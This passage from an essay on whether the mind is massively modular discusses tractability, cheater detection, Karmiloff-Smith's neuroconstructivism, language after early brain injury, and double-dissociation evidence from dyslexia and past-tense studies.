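Carruthers also applies the argument from tractability to the whole mind. All mental processes are computations and must be tractable, and in his view only systems with wide-scope encapsulation can be tractable. The mind must therefore consist entirely of such systems, and so is probably massively modular.

Samuels's objection about perception applies here too, because a system can have access to everything without examining all of it. Even defenders of massive modularity describe such systems. Barrett and Kurzban, following the psychologist Steven Pinker, compare a central module to an internet search engine, which is specialized but has access to the whole internet.

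The objection does not apply, however, to wide-scope encapsulation as Chandra and colleagues describe it. A search engine that can reach any page but uses only a few for each answer fits their description exactly. Carruthers's premise is then very plausible but much less informative, because a single general reasoning system that considered a few facts at a time would satisfy it. The inference from tractability to many separate modules therefore fails on either description, since limited access to information does not by itself make a system a module.

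### The input problem

If the mind consisted entirely of domain-specific modules, something would have to send each input to the right one. When someone sees two people exchanging goods while a dog approaches, for example, the exchange has to go to one module and the dog to another. In 2000 Fodor argued that whatever does the sorting must accept inputs from both domains, and so must be more general than either module. In his illustration, a mind has one device for triangles and another for squares, and whatever tells the shapes apart has to take in both. Adding another specialized device to do the sorting only raises the question of what sends that device its inputs.

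Barrett replies that modules can select their own inputs. In a cell, many enzymes float among the same molecules, and each binds only to those that fit its shape, so no separate mechanism has to deliver them. Likewise, perceptual systems could post their results in a shared workspace, where each module would respond to whatever matched its template. Barrett and Kurzban give the simpler example of light and sound, which both reach the eyes and the ears, though eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound.

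This shows that specialized devices don't always need a sorter. How far it helps depends on what the template has to match. Light differs physically from sound, and a snake has a characteristic shape, but cases of cheating need not look alike. Taking a pension too early looks nothing like borrowing a car without permission. A cheater-detection module could recognize both if another system had already represented them as taking a benefit without meeting a requirement. But representing them that way is a large part of what the module was supposed to do, and the system that does it must deal with pensions, cars and much else.

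Carruthers considers the related problem of how the outputs of different modules are combined. Someone deciding whether to lend a neighbor a ladder may think about the neighbor's honesty, the ladder's strength and the weather, and one module is unlikely to cover all three. Carruthers suggests that language combines them, because a single sentence can mention them all. This may be right, but it gives the language system a role in thought on any subject, which is much of what Fodor wanted from a central system.

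### A system for reasoning about minds

Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to people, is a good test of whether one kind of reasoning can be isolated from the rest. To guess why a student walked past a café, an observer needs to know about cafés, money and opening hours as well as minds.

Chandra and colleagues find this difficulty in computer models of theory of mind. In one earlier model, a hungry student walks around a campus looking for food trucks. The model infers from the student's route which food the student prefers and where the student thinks the trucks are, and its inferences are close to people's. But its code mixes rules about how beliefs and desires lead to action with rules about walking distances and brick walls. The model needs the rules about walls to explain the student's route, so it is not a model of theory of mind alone.

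Their solution is to treat a theory of mind as a programming language rather than a program. They compare it to SQL, a language for searching databases. A programmer can use SQL to find cheap two-bedroom apartments near a station, but the programmer has to supply the information about apartments because SQL contains none. Their own example, a language called memo, has basic terms that include "knows," "wants" and "chooses." Its compiler, the software that runs programs written in it, contains general rules for how agents act and revise their beliefs. Facts about particular things, such as food trucks, come from outside the language and are added for each situation.

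The same method can join two specialized systems. In a classic experiment, infants watch a figure jump toward a goal while a screen hides the space beneath the jump. Adults infer that there is an obstacle behind the screen, because jumping would otherwise waste effort. Chandra and colleagues reproduced this inference by connecting memo to separate software that simulates physical objects. Neither program contained the other's theory, and their developers had never communicated.

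Something still has to decide which facts to supply. For this, the paper builds on a proposal by Wong and colleagues (2025) that the mind first retrieves relevant knowledge by association and then writes a small program for the situation. In the demonstration, a large language model trained on much of the internet does both. In one test problem, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The language model lists the campuses, estimates how suitable each form of transport would be and writes a program in memo. Running the program shows that Travis probably doesn't think his friend is at the Irvine campus. When the question is only which of two drives is shorter, the language model writes ordinary code without memo.

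This is a good answer to the claim that a specialized system for reasoning about minds is impossible. It is weaker support for massive modularity, because the component that finds relevant facts can draw on knowledge of any subject. The design resembles Fodor's central system with access to a specialized tool. It also weakens his pessimism somewhat. Researchers can now build a machine that picks out relevant facts across many subjects, but building one does not explain how people do it, or even fully how the machine does.

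### Detecting cheaters

The most discussed evidence for a module within reasoning comes from the Wason selection task. People see cards and a rule, such as "every card with an X has a 5 on its reverse", and choose which cards to turn over to check whether any card breaks the rule. The correct choices are the card with an X and any card with a number other than 5, because only an X paired with another number breaks the rule.

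People choose differently when the rule concerns a social exchange. Barrett and Kurzban describe an experiment with the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Participants who imagined themselves as workers looked for employers who had withheld an earned pension, while those who imagined themselves as employers looked for people drawing a pension they hadn't earned. An unearned pension doesn't break the rule, which doesn't cover people who have worked for less than 15 years, so these participants were looking for cheating rather than applying logic.

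Cosmides and Tooby attribute such results to a mechanism for detecting cheaters. But imagining oneself as an employer also changes how one interprets the rule and which cases seem worth checking, which could affect the answers of a general reasoning system too. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that Sperber, though enthusiastic about modules, was among those who denied that the task could support such strong claims.

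Evidence also came from a patient with a brain injury, whom Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and two other colleagues described in 2002. The patient, R.M., had damage on both sides of the limbic system, which helps to process emotional and social information. R.M. did much worse on problems about social exchange than on problems with the same logical form about precautions, such as wearing protective equipment for a dangerous job. The Washington Post's *Human brain wired to spot cheaters* (2002) reported that R.M. performed normally on other tests. Cosmides and Tooby's Center for Evolutionary Psychology presents the case as especially valuable because the earlier evidence came from laboratory experiments on people with intact brains.

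The comparison makes a general failure of logic unlikely. But the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that problems with social exchange come with other social impairments. In a brain imaging study, *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, Ermer, Guerin and colleagues found that reasoning about social exchange engages areas associated with theory of mind, while reasoning about precautions does not. Judging whether someone is cheating requires considering what each side wants and intends, which is mostly unnecessary when judging whether someone is working safely. A patient who had lost some ability to understand other people could therefore show R.M.'s pattern without having lost a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

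The case is stronger evidence that social reasoning can fail separately from other reasoning than that social reasoning contains a module for exchange. Neither conclusion would show that the system is encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because an injury can destroy a system that had access to everything the person knew.

### Two senses of "module"

The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides have been talking past each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish a functional level, at which researchers ask what job a mechanism does, from an intentional level, at which researchers treat the person as an agent with beliefs and aims. At the functional level, a blink at a friend's outstretched finger is the work of a mechanism that protects the eye, while at the intentional level it happens regardless of what the person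 believes about the friend. Pietraszewski and Wertz think defenders of massive modularity use the functional level, where a module is a specialized mechanism, and its opponents use the intentional level, where a module is a part of the mind outside the agent's influence.

This explains some of the disagreement. Evidence that people combine many sources of information when they reason counts against modules in Fodor's sense but not in Barrett and Kurzban's, and Barrett and Kurzban doubt that it is useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular. The two sides even disagree about encapsulation. Sperber considers the device that applies modus ponens a perfect module, because it outputs "Q" even when the person has evidence elsewhere that "Q" is false. Fodor argued that it was not encapsulated, since people could use it to reason about anything. Sperber's usage seems better here, because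 the range of inputs a device accepts is a matter of domain specificity.

The philosopher Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity require modules to be domain-specific as well as specialized for a job. Some of their opponents also care more about domain specificity than encapsulation. Both groups are therefore addressing the same question when they disagree about how much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms. Carruthers is not confused about the word "module" either, since he explicitly rejects Fodor's definition.

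Egeland's reply seems right about the main issue, even though much of the argument has been about words. Sperber holds that no single part of the mind does the thinking with free access to all the mind's information. Fodor believed that people have at least one system that can combine knowledge from any subject. Redefining "module" doesn't settle which of them is right, but evidence about whether people use the same mechanism to reason about unrelated subjects could.

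## Innate modules or modules formed in development

Fodor expected most modules to be innate. In his 1983 book, he held that the brain systems behind them develop in internally fixed patterns "under the impact of environmental releasers." Many developmental psychologists think instead that infants start with much less specialized systems, which become modules as the child uses them. Reading may be a learned module, since nobody is born able to read and adults' beliefs may not affect how they see written words.

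### Triggering and learning

A releaser, or trigger, sets off a process of growth without supplying the content of the result. For example, shorter days cause many plants to flower but don't specify how to build a flower. In learning, the result depends on the content of the experience, as when someone reads that Lima is the capital of Peru and comes to believe it. An innate system in Fodor's sense may therefore need a certain experience to develop, and it may appear long after birth, as adult teeth do.

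Language is the standard example for nativists, who think that much of the mind's specialized structure is innate. It is also a difficult example for them, because a child in Osaka learns Japanese, not English. If speech were only a trigger, any speech should produce the same language. Chomsky proposed that children are born with a Universal Grammar, which contains principles common to all languages and parameters that work like switches. In a simple version, one switch controls the order of words within phrases. English speakers put the verb before its object and say "to Osaka," while Japanese speakers put the verb last and their word for "to" after "Osaka." A child who notices where the verbs go could then work out the order of words in other phrases. Setting a parameter lies somewhere between triggering and learning, because the child uses experience to select among innate options.

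Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, lists ten arguments for this view and rejects them all. Several concern how children acquire language. Nativists say children learn it quickly and without lessons, pass through the same stages, and arrive at the same grammar even though they hear different sentences. They also argue that children know things about grammar for which their experience provides no evidence.

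Dąbrowska replies that children have a great deal of evidence. A child who hears speech for eight hours a day from age one to five hears about 42 million words. The stages of language acquisition also vary more than nativists suggest. Some children combine words at 14 months, others only after their second birthday. English-speaking children typically master passive sentences at four or five, while children learning Inuktitut may do so at two. Some children start with single words and join them, while others start with whole phrases and later break them up. Adults also differ in their grammar.

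These differences are a problem for the claim that language develops on a fixed schedule, which is one of the nine marks of a module. They are less of a problem for innateness, since innate traits such as adult teeth also appear at different ages. Hearing 42 million words also will not help a child learn a rule if the sentences that would reveal it are missing. Dąbrowska replies that the missing evidence concerns the abstract rules that Chomsky's followers describe, and that children could learn simpler kinds of grammar from what they hear.

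Dąbrowska also describes Jim, a hearing child whose deaf parents signed to each other but not to him. By three years and nine months, Jim had watched a lot of television and sometimes played with hearing children, but he had spent little time with hearing adults. He used only 37% of the grammatical endings and small words that his sentences needed, compared with 64 to 81% for other children whose sentences were as long as his. Once adults began talking with him individually, Jim improved rapidly, and before he turned seven he was above the level for his age on most measures.

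Jim's case shows that overhearing a language may not be enough to acquire it. A nativist could reply that conversation is the trigger, and that Jim caught up quickly because the system was ready. This is possible, but a trigger that consists of years of conversation is hard to distinguish from learning. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* (2023) reports that deaf adults who started learning American Sign Language at a later age judged its grammar less accurately, and that limited access to language in childhood was associated with differences in two language regions of the left hemisphere. This evidence also fits both views, because those regions might have lacked either a trigger at the right time or material to learn from.

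### From domain-relevant to domain-specific

The best-known alternative to innate modules comes from Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist who trained in Jean Piaget's department in Geneva. Thomas and Johnson recount in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism* that she once wrote that the basic syntax of language was "innately specified and modular," and only later rejected the idea.

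In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), Karmiloff-Smith sets out her later view, neuroconstructivism. On this account, a specialized system forms as follows:

1. An infant's brain mechanisms differ in small ways from birth, for example in how easily their neurons fire or how early they mature.
2. These differences make each mechanism "domain-relevant." It suits some kinds of input better than others, but it can process the others less efficiently.
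3. The mechanism repeatedly processes the input that suits it best.
4. This use changes the mechanism until it deals with that kind of input alone. It has become domain-specific.
5. An injury in adulthood can then disable it and spare other abilities.

Karmiloff-Smith gives the example of a learning mechanism with a feedback loop, which returns some of the mechanism's output to it as input. The mechanism can therefore relate what is happening now to what happened a moment ago, which makes it better suited to sequences than to still pictures. Speech is a sequence, so over several years the mechanism might come to process only language, even though it was not specific to language at the start. Karmiloff-Smith calls this gradual specialization modularization.

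A domain-relevant mechanism also differs from a general one. If people have one general mechanism for inhibition, the ability to hold back a response, a fault in it should affect everything they do. If they instead have separate innate mechanisms for inhibition in language, movement and thinking about minds, a fault in one should not affect the others. If the mechanism is domain-relevant, an early fault should do most harm in the domain that the mechanism suits best and some harm elsewhere.

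The three positions compare roughly as follows.

| | Nativism | Empiricism | Neuroconstructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is innate | Specialized modules | A general ability to learn | Small differences that suit mechanisms to certain inputs |
| What experience does | Triggers the modules and selects among built-in options | Supplies the structure of the mind directly | Gradually makes the mechanisms specialized |
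| Expected effect of a genetic fault | One module fails and the rest develop normally | A general weakness in processing or learning | Many effects, some much stronger than others |

Karmiloff-Smith's comparison makes her opponents' views look simpler than many of them are. She accepts that everyone in the debate gives some role to both genes and environment. They disagree about how much detail is innate and how closely that detail is tied to one subject. She also objects that both nativists and empiricists treat the environment as static. As children develop, they attend to different things and process them in new ways, so the same room or conversation provides different input at age one than at age three.

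Modularization explains how a system could become domain-specific, but not how it could become encapsulated. Encapsulation could arise if infant brains begin with many connections between systems and some of these weaken as each system specializes. Adults could then have encapsulated perceptual systems, much as Fodor described, without any of them being innate. Fodor's account of how adults perceive therefore doesn't depend on his nativism, though his belief in a fixed human nature does.

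### The two-channel network

Karmiloff-Smith supports her account with a computer model of two pathways in the visual cortex, which Randall O'Reilly and James McClelland reported in 1992. The dorsal pathway, which runs toward the top of the brain, helps people locate objects, and the ventral pathway, along the underside, helps identify them. Some patients with brain damage can locate objects they can't identify, and others show the reverse. Infants can follow a new object with their eyes before they can categorize it. Some neuropsychologists concluded that the two pathways must be innately specified.

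The model was a simple neural network, a set of connected units whose connections change with experience. It had a hidden layer between its input and output layers. The hidden layer contained two channels that received identical input and differed only in how quickly their activity changed. After training, Karmiloff-Smith reports, the fast channel represented where objects were, and the slow channel represented what they were.

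The likely reason is that an object usually stays the same while its position changes. Suppose a cup slides from left to right. The slow units are still active from the cup's first position when it reaches the second, so the network links both positions to the same units, which come to respond to the cup wherever it is. The fast units have already changed by then, and can track each new position.

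The model shows that a division of labor can emerge without anyone building it in, so specialized pathways in adults don't imply innately specified pathways in infants. The model doesn't show that the human visual system develops this way. O'Reilly and McClelland also had to supply the two channels, the difference in speed and the learning rule. A nativist could say that evolution provides these, and that a fast channel is an innate "where" system if natural selection made it fast because speed helps animals locate things.

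Vision is also a favorable case, because an object's position and identity change at different rates. It is harder to think of a simple physical difference that would lead one channel to specialize in grammar and another in other people's beliefs.

Later models produce similar divisions from other starting points. *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (2021) describes a network with two pathways, trained only to predict its visual input. The network came to resemble both visual pathways of the mouse. *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation* attributes the division in human brains more to different learning goals than to different signals from the retina. *From Tasks to Topology* (2025) describes a single network trained to classify objects and to predict how to grasp them. Two pathways formed in this network, although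 it initially had no modular structure.

These results make the general idea more plausible, but they weaken the case for any particular version of it. If differences in speed, goals and tasks can each lead to separate pathways, a model that develops such pathways is weak evidence about which cause operates in infants.

### Nativist replies

Nativists can accept that children learn a great deal and still hold that the mechanism they learn with is innate and specialized. For example, young indigo buntings learn which part of the sky stays still while the stars turn around it, and later use it to find their way when they migrate at night. When the ornithologist Stephen Emlen raised some buntings under a planetarium sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, they took their bearings from Betelgeuse. The birds learned where the center was, but they seem to have been born with a mechanism for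 finding it. Learning by itself is therefore no evidence against an innate module, so Karmiloff-Smith needs the stronger claim that the mechanisms human infants learn with are not yet dedicated to one subject.

Another reply extends the idea of parameters from grammar to modules in general. In the 1990s, the philosopher Gabriel Segal proposed that experience could set a module's parameters, so that an innate module would pass through several states as a child grows. Brian Scholl and the psychologist Alan Leslie similarly argued that a module can have a specific innate basis and still develop. If they are right, changes in a child's abilities don't show that the child is building a module from something less specialized.

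This reply makes a testable claim only if the options are limited. A module with a few switches can develop in only a few ways, while neuroconstructivists expect some children to reach outcomes outside any fixed set, such as the unusual way people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, appear to recognize faces. Even for grammar, where the idea is most developed, its supporters disagree about how many switches, or parameters, there are. Dąbrowska compares lists of 10 and 13 parameters and finds that they share only three. Other estimates range from a few to 50 or 100, and one proposal implies thousands. Twenty switches with two positions each already allow more than a million grammars, and with thousands of switches it is hard to imagine a result that the theory would rule out.

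Nativists also appeal to genetics. In 1998, Karmiloff-Smith objected that no one had found a gene active in only one region of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. The known genes tended to be active throughout it, which seemed a poor basis for separate innate modules. However, a gene can help distinguish regions without being active in only one. In 2000, the neuroscientist Dennis O'Leary and his colleagues reported that the genes *Emx2* and *Pax6* are active in opposite gradients across the developing cortex of mice. In mice without *Emx2*, areas toward the front of the cortex expanded and those toward the back, including visual areas, shrank.

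This is good evidence that the cortex has a rough innate map. But a gradient that distinguishes the front of the cortex from the back does not specify what each area will compute, such as whether it will process nouns or verbs. Karmiloff-Smith had accepted that researchers might find regional differences, but said they would still have to trace how the effects unfold as the child develops.

She illustrates the difficulty with a Costa Rican family in which half the members over eight generations went deaf. Their hearing began to fail at around age 10 and was gone by 30. The press reported that a gene for hearing had been discovered, but the gene produces a protein that controls the assembly of actin, which forms tiny fibers and helps keep cells rigid. The mutation altered only the last 52 amino acids of the protein and left the first 1,213 intact. Most of the body could function with the altered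 protein, but the hair cells of the ear are very sensitive to a loss of rigidity. Karmiloff-Smith (2001), in *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes*, adds that a gene can contribute to the loss of an ability without being the gene for that ability. This is a sound warning against inferring a specific gene from a specific impairment, though it leaves open how specific the genes behind language are.

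### Language after early brain injury

In most adults, language depends mainly on areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and damage there often causes lasting problems. Infants can sometimes lose the same tissue and still learn to speak normally.

Evelina Fedorenko's group, whose scans showed how selective these areas are in typical adults, studied one such case, a woman they call EG. She was born without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke around the time of birth. She found out at 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. She has a graduate degree and scored in the 98th percentile on a test of verbal ability, although health professionals have told her that she should not have more than a fifth-grade vocabulary. She also learned Russian as an adult, well enough to dream in it.

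For *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (2022), Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues scanned EG twice, three years apart, while she read sentences and lists of made-up words. Her right hemisphere contained a working language network similar to the one in the left hemisphere of 145 other people. Her intact left frontal lobe responded normally to arithmetic but no more strongly to sentences than to made-up words. They concluded that the temporal areas have to be present before language areas can develop in the frontal lobe on the same side.

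If this is right, part of the cortex that usually becomes a language area depends on its connections with other areas to do so, as Karmiloff-Smith would expect. However, the conclusion rests on one person, and a few people in the comparison group also showed no such response in the frontal lobe of their less dominant hemisphere.

*The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) reports contrasting evidence from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that also has language areas. Each side of the cerebellum connects mainly to the opposite side of the cortex, so many researchers assumed that the cortex gives these areas their role. EG's cerebellum responded to language mostly on the left, which matches her right-sided language network. But the right side also responded, and one region there was selective for language, even though the left cortex it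 connects to had no language areas. The right cerebellum also responded to spoken stories in a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere.

The researchers suggest that the cerebellum has some organization of its own. They add that it may receive sound from the brainstem, in which case experience could still be shaping it. The evidence from the girl is also less specific than the evidence from EG, because the researchers compared stories with rest and not with meaningless speech. Some of her response may have come from hearing the stories rather than understanding them.

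One explanation for such recoveries is that both hemispheres handle language in early childhood. In *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists*, Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) argue that children begin with a weaker preference for the left hemisphere than adults have, and that an injury can override it. But in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) scanned 273 children and 107 adults and found the preference as strong at age four as in adulthood. They think earlier studies used tasks that were hard for young children, and so measured activity in a more general network that works on both sides. This seems likely, and it would mean that the right hemisphere can take over language even though the left normally has a clear advantage early on.

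The right hemisphere already handles other tasks, including recognizing emotion in a speaker's voice. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 people who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth with 11 healthy siblings. In the siblings, sentence processing and the recognition of vocal emotion occupied roughly mirror-image areas on opposite sides of the brain. In the stroke group, the two abilities used neighboring areas of the right hemisphere, which overlapped less than expected if language had simply moved to the mirror-image areas.

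The researchers suggest that systems compete to handle features of speech. The system that handles a feature slightly better changes in ways that make it more likely to handle that feature next time, while the other comes to handle something else. This is very close to Karmiloff-Smith's account. However, it is an interpretation of findings from adult and adolescent brains, and nobody observed the areas as they separated.

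These cases may also give too favorable a picture of recovery. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) points out that most people who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. The study of emotional tone excluded people with chronic epilepsy, and EG contacted MIT herself after reading a newspaper article about brain research there, so these people may not be typical. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* (2019) found that language was better in children whose language pathways had shifted further to the right, which implies that the shift succeeds more in some people than in others. Unusual arrangements of language don't only follow strokes. *Predictors of atypical language lateralization in focal epilepsy* (2025) found that early injury to the left hemisphere strongly predicted them, particularly when the injury was in the frontal lobe.

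Both sides can cite a normal function in an unusual place as evidence. If evolution had assigned language to particular tissue on the left, a child who lost that tissue should have lost the ability. EG kept it, so the location of her language system must have depended partly on what happened during development. But a nativist can reply that the innate plan specifies which system to build, not where. EG's network supports normal grammar, and its frontal and temporal parts on the right mirror the usual ones on the left, as one would expect if the brain were following the same plan with different tissue.

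Language in the right hemisphere is largely compatible with both theories. Fodor identified systems by what they do, so his theory allows a language module there. Neuroconstructivists would expect two similar pieces of cortex that receive similar speech to develop in similar ways. The two hemispheres are too similar for this evidence to decide between the theories.

A more demanding test is to give a region input it doesn't normally receive. Experimenters have rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex in animals, and that cortex could then guide some simple visual behavior. This is hard to explain if the cortex's role is fixed from the start. *Against cortical reorganisation* objects that forcing such a change in a laboratory does not show that brains reorganize this way naturally.

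Studies of typical infants would help more, because they could show whether language areas are selective before children have learned much language. Even the youngest children in Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues' study had been listening to speech for four years. Tuckute and colleagues note that language advances most between the ages of one and three, when brain organization is particularly hard to study.

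## What selective impairments show about the structure of the mind

When a person loses one ability but keeps another, psychologists can ask whether the two depend on different parts of the mind. Researchers in cognitive neuropsychology use such cases to study normal thinking. They began with adults who had brain injuries, and some later applied the same reasoning to children who had never acquired an ability.

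### Two patients with opposite problems

The standard example comes from reading aloud. Regular English words, such as "mint," are pronounced as their spelling suggests, while irregular words, such as "pint," are not. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes a patient with surface dyslexia, KT, who could read all the regular words and made-up words in a test but only 47% of the irregular words. People with surface dyslexia often pronounce irregular words as if they were regular, so that "come" rhymes with "home." Another patient, WB, had phonological dyslexia and could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

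KT's case would be weak evidence by itself. Irregular words might simply be harder, in which case any damage to a single reading system would affect them first. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed this problem in 1955 and recommended looking for pairs of patients with opposite patterns, which he called double dissociations. Applied to KT and WB, the argument runs:

1. KT reads made-up words well and irregular words badly.
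2. WB reads most real words well and cannot read made-up words.
3. If both tasks used exactly the same system and differed only in difficulty, damage would always impair the harder task more.
4. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain both patients.
5. The best explanation is that each task depends on a component that the other can do without, and that the two patients have damage to different components.

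On the usual account, one component, or route, converts letters into sounds by rule, and another recognizes whole words and retrieves their pronunciations. KT has lost much of the whole-word route, and WB has lost the rules. Many versions add a third route, from the written word to its meaning and then to its sound.

In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies argues that double dissociation is ordinary scientific evidence, not the "conclusive proof" Teuber called it. Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it. Davies also lists three assumptions behind the method. The mind must consist of somewhat independent components. Brain damage must remove or weaken components without creating new ones, which Coltheart calls subtractivity. All normal people must have the same components (the assumption of universality).

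Researchers can combine KT and WB in one argument because they assume universality. If people's reading systems differed in their basic design, each patient would be evidence only about their own system. The assumption is compatible with a component working better in some people than in others, but Davies notes that under it the complete absence of a component counts as an abnormality.

Neuropsychologists often call these components modules, but a double dissociation is no evidence that they are encapsulated or innate.

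### Dissociations in networks without modules

The main objection to the argument comes from computer models. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines two opposite impairments, one mainly affecting concrete words such as "table" and the other mainly affecting abstract words such as "truth." Plaut trained a neural network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they could rely more on connections that pass activity around repeatedly until the network settles on an answer. Abstract words depended more on the connections that carry information forward from the spelling.

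The network usually made more errors on abstract words when Plaut damaged its forward connections, and more on concrete words when he damaged the connections that help it settle. Random damage in either place could sometimes produce either pattern. A neuropsychologist who saw only the errors might have proposed separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although the network had no such modules.

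Bullinaria replies that the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. The two sets of connections have different roles, so the dissociation does reveal separable parts, even though they don't correspond to the two kinds of word. This seems right, and it suggests a more cautious version of step 5. A double dissociation can be good evidence that a system has parts with different roles without showing what those roles are.

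Bullinaria and the psychologist Nick Chater found that networks whose knowledge is spread evenly over all their connections normally produce a dissociation in only one direction. Regular items survive damage better than irregular ones because they support one another during learning: practice with "dint" also helps with "tint." Such a network can develop something like KT's surface dyslexia but not WB's phonological dyslexia, so WB is the more informative patient.

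There are exceptions. Very common irregular words can survive damage that destroys rare regular ones, so researchers have to compare words that people use about equally often. A double dissociation can also arise when two tasks draw on one resource in different ways. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 80% on one task and 60% on another, while a severely injured patient scores 20% and 30%. Each patient is better at a different task, but the first patient is better than the second at both, so a single damaged resource could explain the results. KT and WB don't fit this explanation well, since KT was far better at made-up words and WB was probably better at irregular ones. (The 90% figure for WB covers real words in general.)

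Double dissociations may also arise by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) describe a single-route network that sometimes seemed to show them after damage. They attribute these cases to the two ends of a bell curve, since damage that varies at random will occasionally hurt one task much more than the other. If researchers publish only their most striking patients, they may be reporting such extremes. This is a serious concern for modest differences, but less so for patients as extreme as KT and WB.

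Chater concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle and that researchers should judge each case on its merits. Brain damage can still be informative. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected it to remain useful even for models with blurred boundaries between their parts, and discussed two such models of spelling. A network has to reproduce the errors that patients make, which is a demanding test for any theory.

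### What the inference assumes about children

Some children who have never had a brain injury read like KT or WB. The neuropsychologist Christine Temple wrote that an expert who saw only the data would have "no apparent criteria" for telling the children from the adults. This similarity suggests, but does not prove, that the children never acquired a component that the adults have lost.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, argue that this conclusion depends on residual normality, the assumption that the rest of the mind develops normally when one ability does not. In an adult with brain damage, the other components formed before the injury, but a child's components have to form while one of them is missing or weak, so they may develop differently.

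The inference also requires a stronger assumption of universality for children with developmental conditions than for adults with brain injuries. The adults' minds were normal before the injury, but the children's may have differed from the start. The inference assumes that a child with dyslexia, for example, still has the usual set of components, with one missing or faulty. If components form gradually through use, as Karmiloff-Smith holds, some children might end up with a different set.

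The assumption of universality may be too simple even for typical adults. In a commentary on the paper, Shu-Chen Li and Ulman Lindenberger cited a finding that English readers use brain areas associated with retrieving words more than Italian readers do. This makes sense because Italian spelling is much more regular. The two groups may simply use the same components to different degrees, which universality allows, but the finding suggests that experience affects how a reading system is organized.

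### Phonological dyslexia in children

Nancy Jackson and Max Coltheart defended applying models of adult reading to children by distinguishing two kinds of cause. The proximal cause of a reading problem is the current fault in the person's reading system, and the distal cause is what produced that fault, such as a stroke, a genetic difference or poor teaching. In their view, an adult and a child with phonological dyslexia can have the same proximal cause, a fault in the route that converts letters into sounds, with different distal causes. Researchers could then identify the fault without knowing how the child had developed.

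Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept the distinction but think that this description of the proximal cause is incomplete. An explanation of why someone reads real words well and made-up words badly has to include both the fault in the letter-to-sound route and the fact that the whole-word routes work well enough to read the real words. In an adult who read normally before a stroke, the whole-word routes may be much as they were, but in a child they have developed alongside the faulty route, and all the routes may work atypically.

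A child who can't sound out a new word has to learn it as a whole, perhaps with help from an adult or the rest of the sentence. After years of this, the child's whole-word route might have become better at detecting similarities between words, or it might contain fewer words because the child reads less. A score of 90% on a test of familiar words would not show which had happened.

In their commentary, Jackson and Coltheart said they had never assumed residual normality. They had written that a single problem might affect a developing system more widely than an adult one, and that children who read one type of word badly would often have trouble with the other type too. They still thought that an adult model, with suitable changes, could describe a child's reading system at a given moment.

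This removes much of the disagreement. Proximal and distal causes differ, and a teacher planning lessons may mainly need to know the proximal one. But when several internal arrangements could produce the same scores, knowing how the child developed may be the best way to choose between them. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith add that a description of the finished system must describe something that could have arisen through a child's development.

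### The past-tense dispute

The English past tense became another test case because it also has regular and irregular forms. Most verbs, including new ones, add "-ed," so a person who learns the made-up verb "wug" will say "wugged." About 150 verbs are exceptions, such as "go," which becomes "went." The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that one mechanism applies the rule and another stores the exceptions.

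Some adults seem to have lost one mechanism or the other. People with Parkinson's disease can make more errors with regular verbs, while people with Alzheimer's disease can make more errors with exceptions. Pinker argued that two developmental conditions show the same contrast. Children with specific language impairment (SLI), whose language develops poorly without an obvious cause such as deafness, rarely applied the rule to new verbs. Children with Williams syndrome reportedly applied the rule freely but had trouble with the exceptions. Pinker called this a "genetic double dissociation," implying that genes can disrupt either mechanism and leave the other intact.

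The evidence for the contrast is weaker than the phrase suggests. In later results, people with SLI did poorly on both regular and irregular verbs, and their advantage for regular verbs was much smaller than usual. The original finding about Williams syndrome came from four participants. When Thomas and other colleagues tested 21, the special difficulty with irregular verbs disappeared once they accounted for the late development of language in Williams syndrome. All children find irregular verbs harder at first, so a general delay can look like a selective problem. The 21 participants were also less likely than the comparison group to apply the regular rule to new verbs.

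Csaba Pléh, Ágnes Lukács and Mihály Racsmány reported related results from Hungarian, where regularity and frequency are easier to separate than in the English past tense. They asked 15 people with Williams syndrome to add endings to nouns and compared them with younger children who had similar vocabularies.

| Type of noun | Williams syndrome, % correct | Children with similar vocabularies, % correct |
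|---|---|---|
| Regular and common | 89 | 99 |
| Regular and rare | 85 | 99 |
| Irregular and common | 74 | 92 |
| Irregular and rare | 66 | 64 |

The people with Williams syndrome did worse on irregular nouns than on regular ones, as Pinker's account predicts. But they also made more mistakes on regular nouns than the children did, which an intact rule should have prevented. They did about as well as the children on rare irregular nouns, where the problem should have been greatest.

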